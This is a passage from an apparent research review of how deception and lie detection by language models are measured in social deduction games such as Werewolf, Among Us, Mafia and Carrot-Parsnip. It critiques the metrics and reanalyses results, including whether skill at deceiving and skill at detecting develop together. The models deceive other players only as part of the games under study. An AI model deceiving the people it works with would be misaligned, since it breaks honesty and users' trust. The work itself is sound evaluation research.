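In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) tried to measure detection one statement at a time. Their version of Werewolf has eight players: four villagers, two werewolves, a Seer who can inspect one player's role each night, and a Doctor who can protect somebody. After each statement, the speaker privately records whether it was deceptive. Deception includes leaving out or distorting relevant information, diverting attention, and making things up. The other players record whether they thought the statement was deceptive, and the program scores their answers against the speaker's report.

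Agarwal and colleagues report that werewolves were deceptive in 31% of their turns. Observers had a precision of 71% to 73% and a catch rate of 48%. Their overall accuracy, the share of all judgements, suspicious or trusting, that matched the speaker's report, was 52%.

Precision can be 72% while accuracy is barely above 50% because speakers labelled 69.4% of all statements deceptive. For every 100 judgements, the results would be roughly as follows:

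| | Observer suspects deception | Observer trusts it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker reports deception | 33 | 36 | 69 |
| Speaker reports honesty | 13 | 18 | 31 |
| Total | 46 | 54 | 100 |

Precision is 33 out of 46, or 72%, and accuracy is 33 plus 18 out of 100, or 51%. The models were less accurate than an observer who suspected every statement, whose precision and accuracy would both be 69%. They detected lies very weakly, suspecting 48% of the deceptive statements and about 42% of the honest ones.

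The paper's own counts give somewhat different results from its headline figures. In 1,711 judgements, observers correctly suspected 702 statements, wrongly suspected 213, missed 526 deceptive ones and correctly trusted 270. The base rate of deception was therefore 72%, and observers had a precision of 77%, a catch rate of 57% and an accuracy of 57%. Their catch rate was 13 points above their false-alarm rate of 44%, which is better than the headline figures suggest. Suspecting every statement would still have been more accurate, at 72%.

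The 31% for werewolves seems to be wrong, because in the breakdown by role they labelled 56 of their 74 statements deceptive, or 76%. Speakers labelled 30.6% of all statements honest, so somebody may have mixed up the two figures. The number of statements is also unclear. The abstract gives 7,320 from 100 games, but the breakdown covers only 324, or ten games at the reported average of 32.4 statements per game.

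Speakers' own reports are useful because only the speaker can say whether it left something out on purpose, and each report includes an explanation that may help to separate lies from mistakes. But the labels in *WOLF* look too broad to be useful. Villagers, who have no secret role to hide, called 71% of their own statements deceptive, almost as many as the werewolves did. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to hedging and cautious omissions.

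Wrong labels also make good observers look worse. Suppose half of 100 statements are deceptive, and speakers mislabel ten of the deceptive ones and ten of the honest ones. An observer who judged every statement correctly would appear to catch only 80% of the deception and to have a false-alarm rate of 20%. If werewolves in particular labeled their lies as honest, observers would be marked wrong for detecting those lies.

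The labels can also overstate how well observers detect deception. If the speaker and the observers are copies of one model, they may share an odd idea of what counts as deceptive. They would then agree on the labels, and the observers would get credit for detection even if the statement misled nobody. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are subjective and that asking players to assess their own honesty may change how they play.

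Casey and colleagues avoid self-reports. Three judge models label each message without access to the players' roles, the location of the deadly room or the outcome of the game. A program then combines those labels with the facts of the game. On a small sample of 24 games, human annotators agreed with the resulting categories 85% of the time on average.

### Winning without deceiving anyone

*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) measures deception by its effect on listeners in AmongUs-X, a version of Among Us. Impostors win by killing enough of the crew or by surviving until time runs out. The crew wins by finishing its tasks or voting out the impostors. Before and after each discussion, every living player rates how likely each of the others is to be an impostor.

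Detection skill is one minus the average squared error of these probabilities, so a perfect detector scores 1. Deceptive skill is how much the crew's suspicion of an impostor falls during the discussion. An impostor scores 0.10 if suspicion falls from 40% to 30%, and −0.10 if it rises from 40% to 50%.

Mirakhor tested 21 models from seven families in 8,718 games. In 1,920 of these, copies of one model played both sides. Every model had a negative deception score in these games, from −0.005 to −0.167, meaning that its impostors were, on average, more suspected after a discussion than before it. Impostors still won about a quarter of these games.

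In the other 6,798 games, different models played the two sides. Models that won more often as crew were usually better detectors, with a correlation of 0.81. Models that won more often as impostors were not clearly better deceivers, with a correlation of 0.22 and a 95% confidence interval that included zero. Impostor wins correlated more strongly, at 0.47, with a score for killing and surviving, which is how impostors win. *MINDGAMES (2026)* describes a similar problem in Secret Mafia, where rankings can reflect how well a model copes with opponents' failures as much as its strategy.

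An impostor's lies may have helped it even if its deception score is negative. Suspicion may rise because other players report what they saw, and it might have risen further if the impostor had said nothing. To measure the effect of the lies, researchers would have to replay the same discussion with the impostor silent or telling the truth.

The program also helped both sides. When a player claimed to have been somewhere that the program's log contradicted, it could add a "LIE DETECTED" notice to the listeners' prompts. It offered impostors a choice of three ready-made lies and rejected statements that revealed their role. Mirakhor added these aids so that confused models wouldn't spoil the measurements, but the notices identify some lies for the crew and probably make lying less effective.

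The detection scores don't fully support Mirakhor's claim that the models have solved detection but not deception. With four crewmates and two impostors, an uninformed crewmate who gave each of the other five players a 40% chance of being an impostor would score 0.76 before anyone had died. In games between copies of the same model, the average score in that set-up was 0.75. With one impostor among five players, the same kind of guess would score 0.81, and the models averaged 0.87. The models seem to have detected a lone impostor fairly well, but with two impostors their probabilities were about as accurate as an uninformed guess.

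### Do good deceivers make good detectors?

A model that understands what others believe could use that understanding both to fool them and to avoid being fooled. If the two skills always improved together, training a model to detect lies better would also make it better at lying.

Olson and colleagues think the two skills develop together. In LieCraft, models with higher accusation scores also tended to succeed more often as defectors. But they don't report a correlation for the 12 models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most successful defector while Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best accuser. Gemini came second to last in the overall ranking by game results. A defector's success depends on the cards and the other players' votes as well as on what it says, so it isn't a pure measure of deceptive skill.

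AmongUs-X seems to show the opposite. When copies of one model played both sides, detection and deception had a correlation of −0.75. Most of this could come from the design. An impostor has to fool several copies of its own model, so the better the model is at detection, the lower its deception score tends to be. The same effect may explain why impostors' wins correlated fairly strongly with deception in these games (0.65), though Mirakhor's text describes the relationship as flat.

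Comparing deceivers fairly requires giving them the same audience. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, do this for the game Mafia by having GPT-4-Turbo read the transcripts and guess who the mafia are. They count less accurate guesses as better deception, but a model might fool GPT-4-Turbo and not other judges.

AmongUs-X's games between different models are also more informative than its games between copies of the same model. In the games between different models, larger open-weight models were better detectors but not better deceivers. However, the models did not all face the same opponents, because the 20 models played only 74 of the 380 possible pairings of crew and impostor.

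A small experiment with a simpler game, Carrot-Parsnip, matched opponents more evenly. Five players talk for three rounds and then vote. One of them is secretly the Parsnip, and the other four, the Carrots, win if at least three players vote to eliminate it. The conversation is the only evidence. If the Carrots always agreed on a random player, they would win 20% of games.

Five inexpensive models each played 50 games as the Carrots and 50 as the Parsnip. In each role, a model played ten games against each of the five models, including itself. The published table appears to have its two results columns swapped, since it contradicts the accompanying text and an earlier run with GPT-4o mini. These are the results with the columns corrected.

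| Model | Games won as the Carrots | Games won as the Parsnip |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 78% | 64% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32% | 76% |
| Ministral 8B | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 22% | 50% |

Grok was the best at finding the Parsnip, by a margin much too large to be luck. It was only about average at being the Parsnip. Its 64% in that role comes from 50 games, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 50% to 76%, so it could be a somewhat better or worse deceiver than most of the other models.

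Grok might have been spotting an unfamiliar style of speech instead of deception, since four Groks usually faced one outsider. A further 100 games tested this. Four Groks played with Claude Haiku 3, which was the Parsnip in half the games and an ordinary Carrot in the other half. The players knew only that both versions were equally likely. The Groks eliminated Haiku in 23 of the 50 games when it was the Parsnip (46%) and in five of the 50 when it wasn't (10%), so style can't explain most of Grok's success. Haiku may have been easy to catch, because Parsnips in this game tended to give themselves away by accusing others without evidence.

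These results show that a model can be much better than its rivals at detecting lies without being much better at deceiving. The two skills could still be linked across a wider range of ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, won all ten of its games as the Parsnip against Grok. When Sonnet played against copies of itself, under slightly different rules, the Parsnip won five of nine games and the Carrots won three. Sonnet may therefore be better than Grok at both skills, though nine games are too few to be sure.
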